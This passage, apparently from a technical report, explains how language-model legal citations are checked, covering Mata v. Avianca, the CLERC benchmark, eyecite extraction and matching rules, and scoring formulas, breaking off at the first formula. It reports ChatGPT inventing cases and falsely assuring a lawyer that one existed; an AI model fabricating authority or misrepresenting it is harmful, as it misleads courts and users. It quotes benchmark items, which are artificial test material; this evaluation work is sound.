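# Measuring whether language-model legal analysis cites real authority

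## Legal citations and the ways a model can get them wrong

Citation checking tests the legal writing of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An evaluator has a model write a legal analysis, then checks every court decision it cites against a list or database of real decisions. The test matters because models sometimes cite decisions that no court issued, in prose that reads like a competent lawyer's, and lawyers have filed such prose in court.

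The United States, like England and most of Canada, has a common-law system, in which much of the law comes from judges' rulings in earlier disputes. For example, a treaty may give an injured passenger two years to sue an airline but leave open whether the airline's bankruptcy pauses that period. A court then has to decide, and once a higher court has ruled, the courts below it must follow that ruling when the question comes up again. Rulings from courts elsewhere are not binding, though a judge may find them persuasive. A lawyer who tells a judge what the law is therefore has to cite a source for it, which lawyers call an authority. Martin (2013), in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, counts statutes, regulations and earlier appellate decisions among the authorities that lawyers and judges cite. Tests of language models mostly check citations to decisions.

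According to Martin, a citation should identify the document and the part of it that the writer means, give readers enough information to find that part in whatever sources they have, and help them decide whether it is worth looking up. Verma (2026) explains in *Is this Citation on Point?* that a legal citation also represents that the authority supports the claim beside it, and American lawyers have a professional duty to verify this before they file. A judge reading a brief may therefore assume that the cited decision exists, that it is where the lawyer says it is, and that the cited page supports the sentence. Experienced readers, Martin observes, learn to follow an argument straight through the citations embedded in it, but this is safe only if the citations are sound.

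### The parts of a citation

An ordinary American legal citation is *Fishoff v. Coty Inc.*, 634 F.3d 647, 654 (2d Cir. 2011). In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), federal judge P. Kevin Castel cited it for the point that a lawyer does not necessarily deserve a penalty for arguing a theory that is unlikely to succeed.

| Part | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | Fishoff v. Coty Inc. | The parties to the dispute |
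| Volume | 634 | The volume that contains the decision |
| Reporter | F.3d | The Federal Reporter, third series |
| First page | 647 | The page on which the decision begins |
| Pinpoint | 654 | The page on which the cited statement should appear |
| Court | 2d Cir. | The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit |
| Year | 2011 | The year of the decision |

A reporter is a series of volumes that prints court decisions. A reporter citation gives the volume number, the reporter's abbreviation and the first page of the case, which are usually enough to find it. The name, court and year are partly redundant, so a checker can use them to catch errors. If 634 F.3d 647 were a case between parties other than those named, or from another court, the citation would be wrong. The pinpoint narrows the search from the whole decision to a page. A guide from Affordable Learning Georgia, a program for free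 textbooks, tells law students to give a pinpoint whenever they quote, paraphrase or refer to a specific part of a source.

Some citations have fewer parts. Verma cites *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.*, 339 U.S. 306, 314 (1950), for the rule that due process requires notice reasonably calculated to inform the interested parties. The citation names no court because "U.S." is the abbreviation for the Supreme Court's own reporter. Many other decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by their number in a commercial database. In 2019 WL 1396975, for example, "WL" stands for Westlaw, a subscription research service.

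Several publishers may print the same decision, each with its own citation. Martin's example is *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a 1989 Supreme Court case on copyright, which appears at 490 U.S. 730, 109 S. Ct. 2166 and 104 L. Ed. 2d 811. These are called parallel citations, and a reader needs only one of them. A program that only compares character strings will treat them as three different cases. The citation that appears in a text can also depend on who printed it. Martin notes that editors at West, which publishes several reporters, have changed citations inside the opinions they print to refer to other West publications. Different decisions can also share a citation. Castel found two brief orders at 92 F.3d 1074, neither of which was the case that was supposed to be there.

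Writers give the full citation once and then abbreviate. "Id.", short for the Latin *idem* ("the same"), refers to the authority cited immediately before. When Castel follows the sentence about *Fishoff* with another that ends in "Id.", he is citing page 654 of *Fishoff*. Another short form keeps the volume, reporter and pinpoint but drops the first page. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example 830 F.3d at 514. To learn which case that is, a reader has to find the full citation earlier in the document or look up page 514 in volume 830.

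### Fabrication and misrepresentation

Fabrication is citing an authority that does not exist, while misrepresentation is citing a real authority that does not support the claim. Verma takes this distinction from earlier work by Dahl and colleagues and considers misrepresentation much harder to detect. The *Mata* opinion contains good examples of both.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. He asked ChatGPT for some, then for more, and Judge Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up."

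One of the results was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation is correctly formatted, and the volume and page exist, but the page falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a different court's decision that begins on page 1291. *Varghese* is a fabricated case, and the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that it was not an authentic ruling of that court.

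When the judge ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. The *Varghese* excerpt cited several cases, including *In re Rimstat, Ltd.*, 212 F.3d 1039 (7th Cir. 2000), a real decision with the correct name and citation. The excerpt cited *Rimstat* as support on the bankruptcy stay, the automatic halt to claims against a bankrupt debtor, but the real decision concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct and does not discuss the stay. Looking up the name and numbers would not have exposed this misrepresentation.

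A few of the invented citations are borderline because they name real cases. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court case at 516 U.S. 217, but the fake opinion cited it as 516 F.3d 1237 and attributed it to the Eleventh Circuit. The volume number is right and the reporter is wrong. The citation to *In re BDC 56 LLC* has the same error, with 330 B.R. in place of 330 F.3d. An evaluator has to decide whether a real case name with a wrong citation counts as a fabrication. Liu and colleagues count every such mismatch as a hallucination, the usual word for false output that a model presents as fact.

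Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited cases and that the few they found did not support the propositions cited. Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* without finding it, and when he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, the answer was that it "does indeed exist." In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm for bad faith and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done when Avianca first questioned the cases.

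In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) recommends a free database lookup to catch fake citations and a careful reading of the case to catch misstatements. Hicks also warns about real decisions that a later court has overturned or set aside, which neither check reliably catches. To find these, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks what later courts have done with each decision.

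### How often courts find false citations

In the latest count, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In June, Liu and colleagues had put the number of filings with fabricated citations at over 1,000, combining Charlotin's data with filings they found themselves.

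The two figures count slightly different things. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. This is usually a fake citation but can be other invented content. One decision can cover many citations. The *Mata* entry, for example, lists ten fabricated and seven misrepresented cases. The total excludes filings whose hallucinations nobody noticed, and converting it into a rate would require knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with a model's help. According to Hicks, most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

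The size of a tally depends on whether it counts fictitious citations or court decisions. National Magazine reports 249 fictitious citations in 138 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. The courts found or presumed that AI was the source in 102 of those decisions.

Liu and colleagues described the number of affected filings as growing year over year. Charlotin's newer figures show a decline within 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count, 117 so far, will rise because the quarter had more than a month left and Charlotin keeps adding examples as they emerge. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered." That may be right, but courts can only find errors that somebody notices, so a fall in findings is weaker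 evidence about the models than a direct test of what they write.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation is one technical remedy. A language model working alone writes citations as it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, so it can easily produce a plausible volume and page number. According to National Magazine, most AI tools open to the public answer requests for case law without consulting a legal database. With retrieval, a search system first finds documents related to the question in a collection and adds their text to the model's prompt. The model can then use real decisions as it writes and copy citations from them. The nonprofit Free Law Project lets AI assistants connect to CourtListener, its free database of court opinions, so that an assistant, as Hicks puts it, "looks up real cases instead of guessing."

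Retrieval lowers the risk but does not remove it. The search may miss the decision that matters, and a model can still cite a real case for a claim it does not support. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems that use retrieval. Those figures come from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, so they describe tools that are now fairly old.

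### What to check against

A reader can't tell from a fluent paragraph whether its authorities are real. Judge Castel called the legal analysis in the fabricated *Varghese* decision gibberish, but he also found that the excerpts filed in *Mata* had some traits "superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions." A single citation in a brief gives a reader far fewer reasons for suspicion than an excerpt does. The evaluator therefore has to compare each citation with a reference collection outside the text. This may be an answer key, which lists the cases a human author cited in the passage the model is trying to write, or a database of as many real decisions as possible.

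The choice between checking against an answer key and checking against a database can reverse the verdict on a single citation. Suppose a judge cited a recent decision for the rule about notice in a paragraph on due process, and a model asked to write the same paragraph cites *Mullane*. The citation fails the answer-key check because the judge cited a different case, but it passes the database check because *Mullane* is a real case. However, *Rimstat*, cited for the bankruptcy stay, also passes the database check.

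Databases also have gaps. Schwartz told the court that when he could not find a case, he thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." This was a poor excuse for filing the case anyway, but the thought was not absurd, because the firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. A failed search looks the same whether a decision is fake or missing from the collection. Free Law Project's bulk checking tool compares citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and, in Hicks's description, flags the ones it cannot find, which does not establish that they are false. Liu and colleagues used both CourtListener and Westlaw to verify the citations in their experiment, and found that restricted access to legal data limits even the best automated checkers. If an evaluator counts every failed search as a fabrication, the same text will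 appear to contain more fabrications when checked against a small collection than against a large one.

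## Turning a court opinion into a test with an answer key

A judge writing an opinion chooses authorities for paragraphs about a particular dispute, which is the task an evaluator wants to set a language model. The evaluator can hide one paragraph of the opinion, have a model write a replacement, and mark the model's citations against the judge's. This requires a collection of opinions but not a complete database of American law. *CLERC* (Case Law Evaluation and Retrieval Corpus; Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024) builds a test of this kind from US federal cases. It also includes a retrieval task, in which a search system has to find the case that a passage cites.

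The team posted a preprint in June 2024 and published the final version, Hou, Weller and colleagues (2025), the following April in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The published version adds "U. S." to the title and rewords some of the abstract, but the headline results are the same.

### How an opinion becomes a test item

The opinions come from the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard Law School's digitized archive of court decisions. Hou and colleagues used all the federal decisions up to September 21, 2021, a total of 1.84 million documents averaging 2,279 words, with 20.7 million citations among them. They chose federal cases because these are widely used and easy to obtain. The text comes from scanned pages, so it contains some misread characters, but the team found the quality generally high.

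The next step is to find an analytical paragraph to hide. Opinions usually open with the parties and the facts and get to the law later. In the team's example, a 1999 decision (99 F. Supp. 2d 1115), the trustees of several benefit funds sued an air-conditioning company. The first two parts introduce the parties and set out the facts. Only in the third, "Conclusions of Law," does the judge explain why a corporate officer is liable and cite cases for it. To see how general the pattern is, the team divided majority opinions into tenths and found more citations per 100 words in the later tenths. The team took a high number of case citations as the sign of an analytical paragraph, because analytical claims in an opinion rest on earlier cases.

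A program picks a random paragraph from the last third of the opinion. It skips the final two paragraphs, which are usually short conclusions, and any paragraph with fewer than two case citations. In an opinion of 60 paragraphs, the candidates are paragraphs 40 to 58, excluding those with too few citations.

This is a rule of thumb, and it lets some odd paragraphs through. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of the same task, reproduces a hidden paragraph that consists only of references to a bankruptcy treatise and three cases. It passes the filter but contains no reasoning. People also find analysis hard to identify. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), two annotators' agreement on ten opinions was 0.88 for background facts but only 0.57 for analysis, where 1 is complete agreement. They also had a separate label for statements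 of a legal rule, which a citation count can't distinguish from analysis. Paragraphs that recite settled rules tend to contain many citations, so CLERC probably includes many such paragraphs.

Everything before the hidden paragraph becomes the draft that the model has to continue. The model has the parties, the facts and the argument so far, like an assistant given a lawyer's half-written document. The cases that the hidden paragraph cites become the answer key.

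The model also receives text from each case in the key. Whole decisions are too long, so the team split them into overlapping 350-word chunks and used RankLLaMA, a language model trained to rank passages by relevance, to select the best chunk from each case. The finished set has about 6,000 items, 1,000 of them for testing. The download page, jhu-clsp's *CLERC* on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, also offers a file almost nine times the size of the training and test files combined, which probably contains plenty of material for more items.

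In one published item, a man named Cleaves had sued a city without a lawyer (*pro se*), and the city had asked the court to dismiss the complaint. In the hidden paragraph, the judge explains how leniently a court should read a *pro se* complaint and cites four cases.

| Case in the answer key | What the judge cited it for | What the supplied passage covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Hughes v. Rowe*, 449 U.S. 5 | Courts hold *pro se* complaints to a less strict standard | The same rule, quoted from an earlier case |
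| *Matzker v. Herr*, 748 F.2d 1142 | *Pro se* claims deserve "fair and meaningful consideration" | The same rule, with a citation to *Hughes* |
| *Estelle v. Gamble*, 429 U.S. 97 | Courts must read *pro se* complaints liberally | The same rule |
| *Bartholet v. Reishauer A.G.*, 953 F.2d 1073 | A complaint need not name the correct legal theory | Federal regulation of employee benefit plans |

For *Bartholet*, the ranking model seems to have picked the wrong part of the decision. The excerpt that Hou and colleagues print has nothing to do with complaints. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote the replacement paragraph, cited the other three cases but not *Bartholet*. The score counts this as GPT-4o's omission, but the model may have had no text that gave it a reason to cite the case.

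### When many cases support the same rule

Marking against the key makes sense only if the judge's citations are the ones a good paragraph should contain. LegalCiteBench, another benchmark with a key taken from opinions, makes the same assumption. The Cleaves item is a hard test of this assumption because federal courts constantly repeat the rule about *pro se* complaints. The supplied passage from *Hughes* introduces the rule with the words "It is settled law."

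GPT-4o cited *Haines v. Kerner*, 404 U.S. 519 (1972), for the rule. *Haines* is a real Supreme Court decision, the citation is correct, and it supports the claim. *Hughes*, the first case in the answer key, even quotes the rule from *Haines*. But the judge in the Cleaves case did not cite *Haines* in the hidden paragraph, so Hou and colleagues mark it as a hallucinated citation. The passage from *Hughes* also cites *Maclin v. Paulson* and *French v. Heyne* for the rule, and a model that cited either would get the same mark. The four supplied passages alone contain at least six cases on lenient reading, three of which are in the answer key. A search of all federal case law would find many more.

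The team says GPT-4o confused the cases it should cite with the cases cited inside them. This explanation has some merit, since GPT-4o had been given a quotation from *Haines* rather than the decision itself, and a careful lawyer would read *Haines* before citing it. Copying citations from other opinions also risks citing a case that a later court has overturned. But these are objections to the method, and the resulting citation was sound. Readers who take "hallucinated" in its usual sense will think GPT-4o invented a case.

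The judge's choice is a much better guide when few cases would support the point. In the air-conditioning dispute, the judge needed authority for holding a corporate officer liable under the federal law on employee benefits. *Kayes v. Pacific Lumber Co.*, a decision of the appeals court directly above, had held officers liable on that basis. Leaving out *Kayes* is probably an important omission, but it counts as one missing citation, the same as citing *Haines* in place of *Matzker*, which omits nothing of substance.

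A key made of citations might also reward a model for naming famous cases. Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, point out that when citations serve as the correct answers, how often courts have cited a case helps predict whether it is one of them. In their tests of search systems, adding citation counts to an ordinary keyword search raised the share of correct cases in the top 1,000 results from 62.3% to 70.9% for the European Court of Human Rights. The counts gave no improvement on CLERC's search queries, so favoring famous cases does not seem to be an easy way to find the right answer there, at least for a search engine.

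The key also fixes the law at the date of the opinion. The judge in the Cleaves case ends by saying that a court may dismiss a complaint only if the plaintiff "can prove no set of facts" that would justify relief. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* in 2007. A citation to *Twombly* in this paragraph would be correct under current law but wrong for the date of the draft, and scoring against the key would count it the same as an invented citation.

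### One judge's paragraph as the standard

CLERC also treats the judge's paragraph as the model of good analysis and scores generated text by its similarity to that paragraph. *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, written soon after by several of the same researchers, argued against this because lawyers can write an acceptable analysis in many ways, and even Supreme Court justices disagree about what the law means. The researchers use the deliberately neutral term "gap" for any difference from the judge's paragraph, and then ask which gaps are errors.

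The researchers, who included a law professor, labeled 40 paragraphs that GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 had written for CLERC. Of the 20 they used to test an automatic classifier, none was roughly equivalent to the judge's paragraph. Many of the differences were harmless. In the bankruptcy item, the judge listed three cases and the generated text spends several paragraphs explaining them, which the team classed as a difference in presentation. A judge may also merge two holdings into one statement, or note that one case reversed another where the model discusses each separately. In 1,000 more paragraphs, a classifier found differences of this kind in 83% of GPT-4o's and 85% of Llama 3's. The true figures are probably lower, since this classifier tended to report too many differences.

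The harmless differences all concern how a writer arranges the citations. The study no longer treats the judge's wording as the single right answer, but it still treats the judge's list of cases that way. It counts a paragraph as a hallucination if it includes a citation that was "not supposed to appear" or omits one that was, so *Haines* would fail here too.

The wording is not always reliable either. In the Cleaves item, the judge's paragraph misquotes the Supreme Court's standard for a complaint, "however inartfully pleaded," as "however unlawfully pleaded." The supplied passages have the correct phrase, and GPT-4o got it right. The mistake could be the judge's or a scanning error.

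The follow-up study rules out the obvious remedy, having several reference paragraphs for each item, as too expensive because legal experts would have to write alternatives that reach the same result. It would be cheaper to widen the answer key by adding the cases that other courts cite for the same rule, starting with those named in the supplied passages. For the Cleaves item, this would add *Haines*, *Maclin* and *French*. Someone would still have to decide which statements amount to the same rule, but that is less work than writing new analysis.

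### Starting with the right cases

CLERC gives the model passages only from cases in the answer key, with no irrelevant decisions mixed in, so a model can find every correct citation by citing every case it receives. A lawyer writing about a problem does not usually have a list of exactly the cases that belong in the next paragraph. Separating writing from search is useful for diagnosis, but a good score then measures only the easier part of the job. Search is harder. The best off-the-shelf method in CLERC's retrieval tests put the cited case in its top 1,000 results less than half the time. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* acknowledges that real systems depend on imperfect retrieval, and that retrieval errors carry over into the text.

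A test closer to legal practice would add passages from plausible but unhelpful cases, or make the model search for cases itself. A citation that isn't in the answer key would then be even harder to interpret, because a good search might well find a case that supports the point better than the one the judge cited.

### Opinions that models may have seen in training

Every opinion in CLERC dates from September 2021 or earlier, and the archive is public. Developers train language models on public text, so a model may have already seen the hidden paragraph and its citations in training. This problem is called contamination, and it can cause the test to measure memory instead of legal writing. The test file is also free to download, so newer models may have trained on the test items themselves.

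Hou and colleagues do not discuss the problem, but one of their results is evidence against it. When they withheld the passages and the list of cases, GPT-4o produced only about 3% of the citations in the answer keys, and the three smaller models produced less than half a percent. Models that had memorized the paragraphs should have done far better. The evidence is not conclusive, because the prompt in that condition did not ask for citations. The models also date from 2024, and larger or newer ones may remember more.

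A model that has seen *Haines* in hundreds of other opinions has learned some law, as a law student does. Prior exposure is a problem only when the model has seen the opinion used in the test and can repeat what the judge wrote.

If the test were built from opinions issued after a model's training data ends, the hidden paragraph would be new to the model, though most of the cases the paragraph cites would be older and possibly familiar. The next model will have a later cutoff, so the evaluator will then need newer opinions.

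A lower score on newer opinions could mean that the model had memorized the older ones, but it could also reflect changes in the law or in judges' writing. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open models on 12 dated collections, including 140,000 citation-matching questions drawn from CLERC opinions of 2006 to 2019. The older the test material, the worse a model's score on it predicted its score on later material. Using only the most recent year's score, instead of the average of all earlier years, cut the prediction error by about a third. Scores can change in either direction. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse at citation prediction on newer scientific papers but better at question answering on newer news articles. Testing several models with different cutoffs on the same opinions would help separate the causes, because if memory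 is responsible, each model's score should fall at its own cutoff.

Even dating the existing items takes some work. Liu, Liu and Tan needed the source opinion and year for each of the 2,851 test queries in CLERC's retrieval half, but their automatic matching found them for only 2,059.

The opinions in CLERC all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so a chatbot is very unlikely to have invented the citations in its answer keys. An evaluator using opinions from 2023 onward would first have to check that the judge's own citations are real.

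## Extracting citations from generated text and matching them

Once a model has written its replacement paragraph, a program must find the citations in it and determine which are in the answer key. Three scores depend on this step. Citation recall is the share of the key that the generated text cites. Citation precision is the share of generated citations that are in the key. The citation false-positive rate is the share of generated citations that are in neither the key nor the draft the model was continuing. If the program misses a citation or treats one case as two, the scores change even though the model's text is the same.

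### How eyecite finds a citation

Eyecite is an open-source program that Free Law Project developed with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab. CourtListener and the Caselaw Access Project have used it on millions of documents, according to its page on PyPI, the public catalog of Python software.

A reporter citation is a number, an abbreviation and another number, but dates such as "12 Dec. 2011" have the same form. Eyecite therefore looks for strings whose middle part is a known reporter. Free Law Project spent months analyzing over 50 million citations to compile the list of reporters and their variant spellings, as Lissner (2024) explains in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*. When eyecite finds a match, it searches the surrounding text for the case name, pinpoint, court and year.

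The next step is normalization, which converts different spellings of a citation to one standard form. In Lissner's example, "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644." In CLERC's Cleaves item, the passage from *Hughes* cites *Haines* as "404 U. S. 519," while GPT-4o wrote "404 U.S. 519." A program that compares raw characters will treat these as different cases because of the extra space. When this happens to a case in the key, recall and precision fall and the false-positive rate rises.

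Some abbreviations stand for several reporters. "H." can mean Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports. For "1 H. 150," Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists two real cases, *Louis v. Steamboat Buckeye* and *Fell v. Parke*. Eyecite can sometimes use the citation's year to choose between reporters.

Eyecite may miss citations to invented reporters, even if it can parse every real American case citation, as Free Law Project believes. For example, Liu and colleagues tested with the false citation 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183, from a series that does not exist. The lookup service has a separate error code for such strings (its example is "33 Umbrella 422"), and an evaluator who counts only recognized citations would leave them out. Citations without numbers are also easy to miss. In a federal case in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham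 v. Nyquist (1974)," a nonexistent case. Leaving out fabrications like these raises precision and lowers the false-positive rate, so a model could score better if its fabrications looked less like real citations.

### Short forms and "Id."

Suppose a paragraph cites *Bush v. Gore*, 531 U.S. 98, 99-100 (2000), and later refers to it as "531 U.S., at 99," "Bush, supra, at 100" and "Id., at 101." ("Supra" is Latin for "above.") Eyecite first extracts all four citations separately. A second function, documented in Free Law Project's *Package eyecite*, then goes through them in order and links each short form to a full citation where possible. A copy of the source code on the website Code Maven contains the default linking rules.

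For "531 U.S., at 99," eyecite looks for an earlier full citation with the same volume and reporter. If several cases fit, it uses the case name to choose. For "Bush, supra," it looks for "Bush" among the parties to the cases already cited, and accepts a match only if exactly one case fits. It links "Id." to the case the previous citation referred to, unless the pinpoint is before the first page of the case or more than 150 pages after it. An "Id." referring to *Bush* must therefore point to a page from 98 to 248.

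Eyecite drops any short form that it cannot link, and it does not link an "Id." that follows a dropped citation. This avoids some false links but also loses some good ones. For example, the default rule rejects "Id. at *10," a normal way to cite a page of an unpublished decision in a commercial database.

If *Bush* is in the answer key and the paragraph cites nothing else, precision should be 100%. An evaluator who extracts the short forms without linking them to the full citation will count four citations, match only one, and report precision of 25%. Recall is unaffected because the full citation still matches, but the false-positive rate will usually rise.

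### CLERC's figures on extraction

Hou and colleagues used eyecite to build the search queries for CLERC's retrieval task. Each query is a 300-word excerpt with one citation sentence removed. Eyecite located the citation, and the team's own program found the sentence's boundaries, usually taking the parties' names as the start and a mark such as a semicolon or closing parenthesis as the end. The team checked 1,000 sentences by hand and found that 87.8% had been correctly identified and removed. An appendix gives an average failure rate of around 11%.

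Both figures measure extraction from scanned text written by judges, not from model output. Some of the failures may be errors in detecting where a sentence ends, with the volume, reporter and page read correctly. Eyecite alone probably does better than 87.8% on this material.

Citations could be easier or harder to extract from generated text than from scanned text. Generated text has no scanning errors of its own, and the prompt that included the cited cases also told the models to mention them by their reporter citations. But models sometimes separate a case's name from its citation or omit the name. GPT-4o mentioned *Haines* early in a sentence and put the citation numbers in parentheses at the end, and it cited *Matzker* only as "(748 F.2d 1142)."

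Hou and colleagues do not describe in the paper how they extracted citations from the models' paragraphs or how often extraction failed. Even a small failure rate could matter, because when they gave four models the cited cases, the false-positive rates differed by only about two percentage points. Extraction errors caused by one model's unusual formatting might therefore change the ranking. An evaluator can check for such errors by marking the citations in a sample of each model's output by hand and comparing them with the extracted ones.

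### When two citations count as the same case

Eyecite treats two full citations as equal if they have the same volume, normalized reporter and page, according to Free Law Project's *Module eyecite.models*. It stores the case name, court, year and pinpoint but does not compare them. A stricter rule also requires the case names to match. Substring matching accepts two citations if one string contains the other.

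The table compares the three rules. The two *Hughes* citations are made up for illustration, and models wrote the other three. The substring column compares the reporter citations without normalizing them.

| Generated citation | Case in the key | Same volume, reporter and page | Substring | Same numbers and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hughes v. Rowe*, 449 US 5 | *Hughes v. Rowe*, 449 U.S. 5 | Match | No match | Match |
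| *Hughes v. Rowe*, 449 U.S. 512 | *Hughes v. Rowe*, 449 U.S. 5 | No match | Match | No match |
| *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348 | *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, 995 F.2d 348 | Match | Match | No match |
| 748 F.2d 1142 | *Matzker v. Herr*, 748 F.2d 1142 | Match | Match | No match |
| P51 F.3d 1449 | *Kayes v. Pacific Lumber Co.*, 51 F.3d 1449 | No match | Match | No match |

Substring matching is easy to program, and it can find "449 U.S. 5" inside a longer citation that includes the name and year. But it also finds "449 U.S. 5" in "449 U.S. 512" and in any other citation to pages 50 to 59 or 500 to 599 of that volume. A model that invented one of these citations would get credit for citing *Hughes*, which would raise its recall and precision and lower its false-positive rate. Cases that begin on a low page number are the most prone to this error. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin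 and Zhou, 2026) has a language model apply a substring rule in both directions.

CLERC's false-positive rate also relies on a substring test. A citation that is not in the key still counts as legitimate if the same characters appear anywhere in the draft. Suppose the draft cites *Kayes*, 51 F.3d 1449, and the model reaches its length limit mid-citation, stopping at "51 F.3d 14." The fragment passes, which lowers the false-positive rate. An "Id." that the evaluator had extracted without linking would also pass in most opinions, because judges use "Id." often. Rejecting any match with a digit directly before or after it would prevent the false matches on page numbers.

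The third row of the table is a real error from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT models draft legal documents. The citation was "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)." The volume and page are real, but they belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A rule that compares only numbers can't detect the mismatch. If *Malcolm* were in the answer key, the model would get credit for a case it never named, which would again raise recall and precision and lower the false-positive rate.

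Name matching needs some tolerance, because writers abbreviate parties differently. When Liu and colleagues swapped case names to create errors for their tests, they used fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are, and accepted a replacement only if its similarity to the original name was below 0.9. An evaluator could use the same kind of score to accept small variations. Some citations have no name at all. GPT-4o's bare "748 F.2d 1142" does lead to *Matzker*, and rejecting it would lower recall and precision and raise the false-positive rate. It seems best to reject a citation when the name contradicts the numbers and to accept it when the name is absent.

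### Parallel citations

GPT-4o cited *Hughes* to three reporters: 449 U.S. 5, 101 S.Ct. 173 and 66 L.Ed.2d 163. CLERC's answer key identifies each case by one reporter citation. If a paragraph cited only *Hughes*, in this form, and the program counted each reporter separately, precision would fall from 100% to 33%, while recall would stay at 100%. The false-positive rate would rise from zero to 67%, unless the other two citations also appeared in the draft. Hou and colleagues scored GPT-4o's paragraph as having five citations, although it cites only four cases.

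Recall falls if the model gives only 101 S.Ct. 173, because nothing matches the key, or if the evaluator enters all three forms of the citation in the key as separate cases. In the second case, a model that cites only 449 U.S. 5, which is enough to find the decision, would get a recall of one-third.

Eyecite detects neighboring parallel citations and copies the parties' names from one to the next, but it compares citations by volume, reporter and page, so it still treats them as unequal. Merging them reliably requires a database that lists every citation for each case. Eyecite lets users supply their own lookup function, and Liu and colleagues got such lists from CourtListener. Without a database, an evaluator can still count a group of neighboring parallel citations as one case and accept the group if any member is in the key.

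### Malformed citations and scanning errors

Meta's Llama 3 wrote "P51 F.3d 1449, 1459 (9th Cir.1995)" when it should have cited *Kayes*. It omitted the case name and put a stray "P" before the volume number. Hou and colleagues count the citation as correct, which is reasonable because a lawyer could still find the case. A strict parser might miss the string, which would lower recall. If the parser extracted the citation but could not match it, precision would fall and the false-positive rate would rise.

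Using substring matching to ignore the "P" is risky, though, because "151 F.3d 1449" also contains "51 F.3d 1449" but refers to a different volume. Stripping stray letters from the volume number and then requiring an exact match is safer.

The opinions in CLERC come from scanned pages, so the citations used to check a model's output can contain scanning errors. If a scanner reads 748 F.2d 1142 as 743 F.2d 1142 in the judge's paragraph, the key may lose *Matzker* or gain a case the judge never cited. If *Matzker* is missing, a model that cites it correctly loses precision, and its false-positive rate rises unless the draft also cites the case. A wrong entry in the key lowers recall, because a good paragraph would have no reason to cite it. Misreadings in the draft can also raise the false-positive rate, because a correct citation will not match the misread one.

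Eyecite has functions for cleaning text before extraction, which its documentation suggests particularly for scanned documents. Cleaning can remove extra spaces but cannot restore a digit that the scanner misread. Since the scans are generally good, these errors probably have little effect on CLERC's averages. They could still greatly affect the result for a single paragraph, where the key may contain only two or three cases.

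### Using a language model to extract citations

A language model can find citations that do not fit a fixed pattern. It could pick out "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" or connect the name *Haines* with numbers at the other end of the sentence. Counting fabricated citations that a parser missed makes both precision and the false-positive rate more accurate, lowering the first and raising the second.

The extracting model may change the citations it reads. If it recognizes *Haines* and silently corrects a wrong page number, a bad citation counts as a good one. This lowers the false-positive rate and, if the case is in the key, raises recall and precision. If the extracting model invents a citation, the error counts against the writing model, lowering its precision and raising its false-positive rate.

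To build their test set from lawyers' briefs, Liu and colleagues used CourtListener's lookup service to extract reporter citations and a pattern-matching program to find pinpoints, which the service does not extract. They used the language model Qwen3-32B to identify case names, quotations and the claims that each case supported, and required everything it extracted to appear word for word in the brief. Applying the same requirement to generated text rules out citations that the extractor invented or corrected, but does not catch those it missed. Missing a correct citation can lower recall and precision, while missing a fabricated one raises precision and lowers the false-positive rate.

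## Citation recall, citation precision and the false-positive rate

After extracting and matching a paragraph's citations, an evaluator can compute all three scores by counting. Hou and colleagues took citation recall and citation precision from earlier work on AI search engines, where they measure whether citations support the sentences they accompany. They added the citation false-positive rate themselves. In CLERC, all three scores depend only on which cases a paragraph cites, not on the claims it cites them for.

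### The three formulas

For one generated paragraph, in slightly simplified notation, the scores are:

$$CR = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in C_r]}{\lvert C_r \rvert}$$

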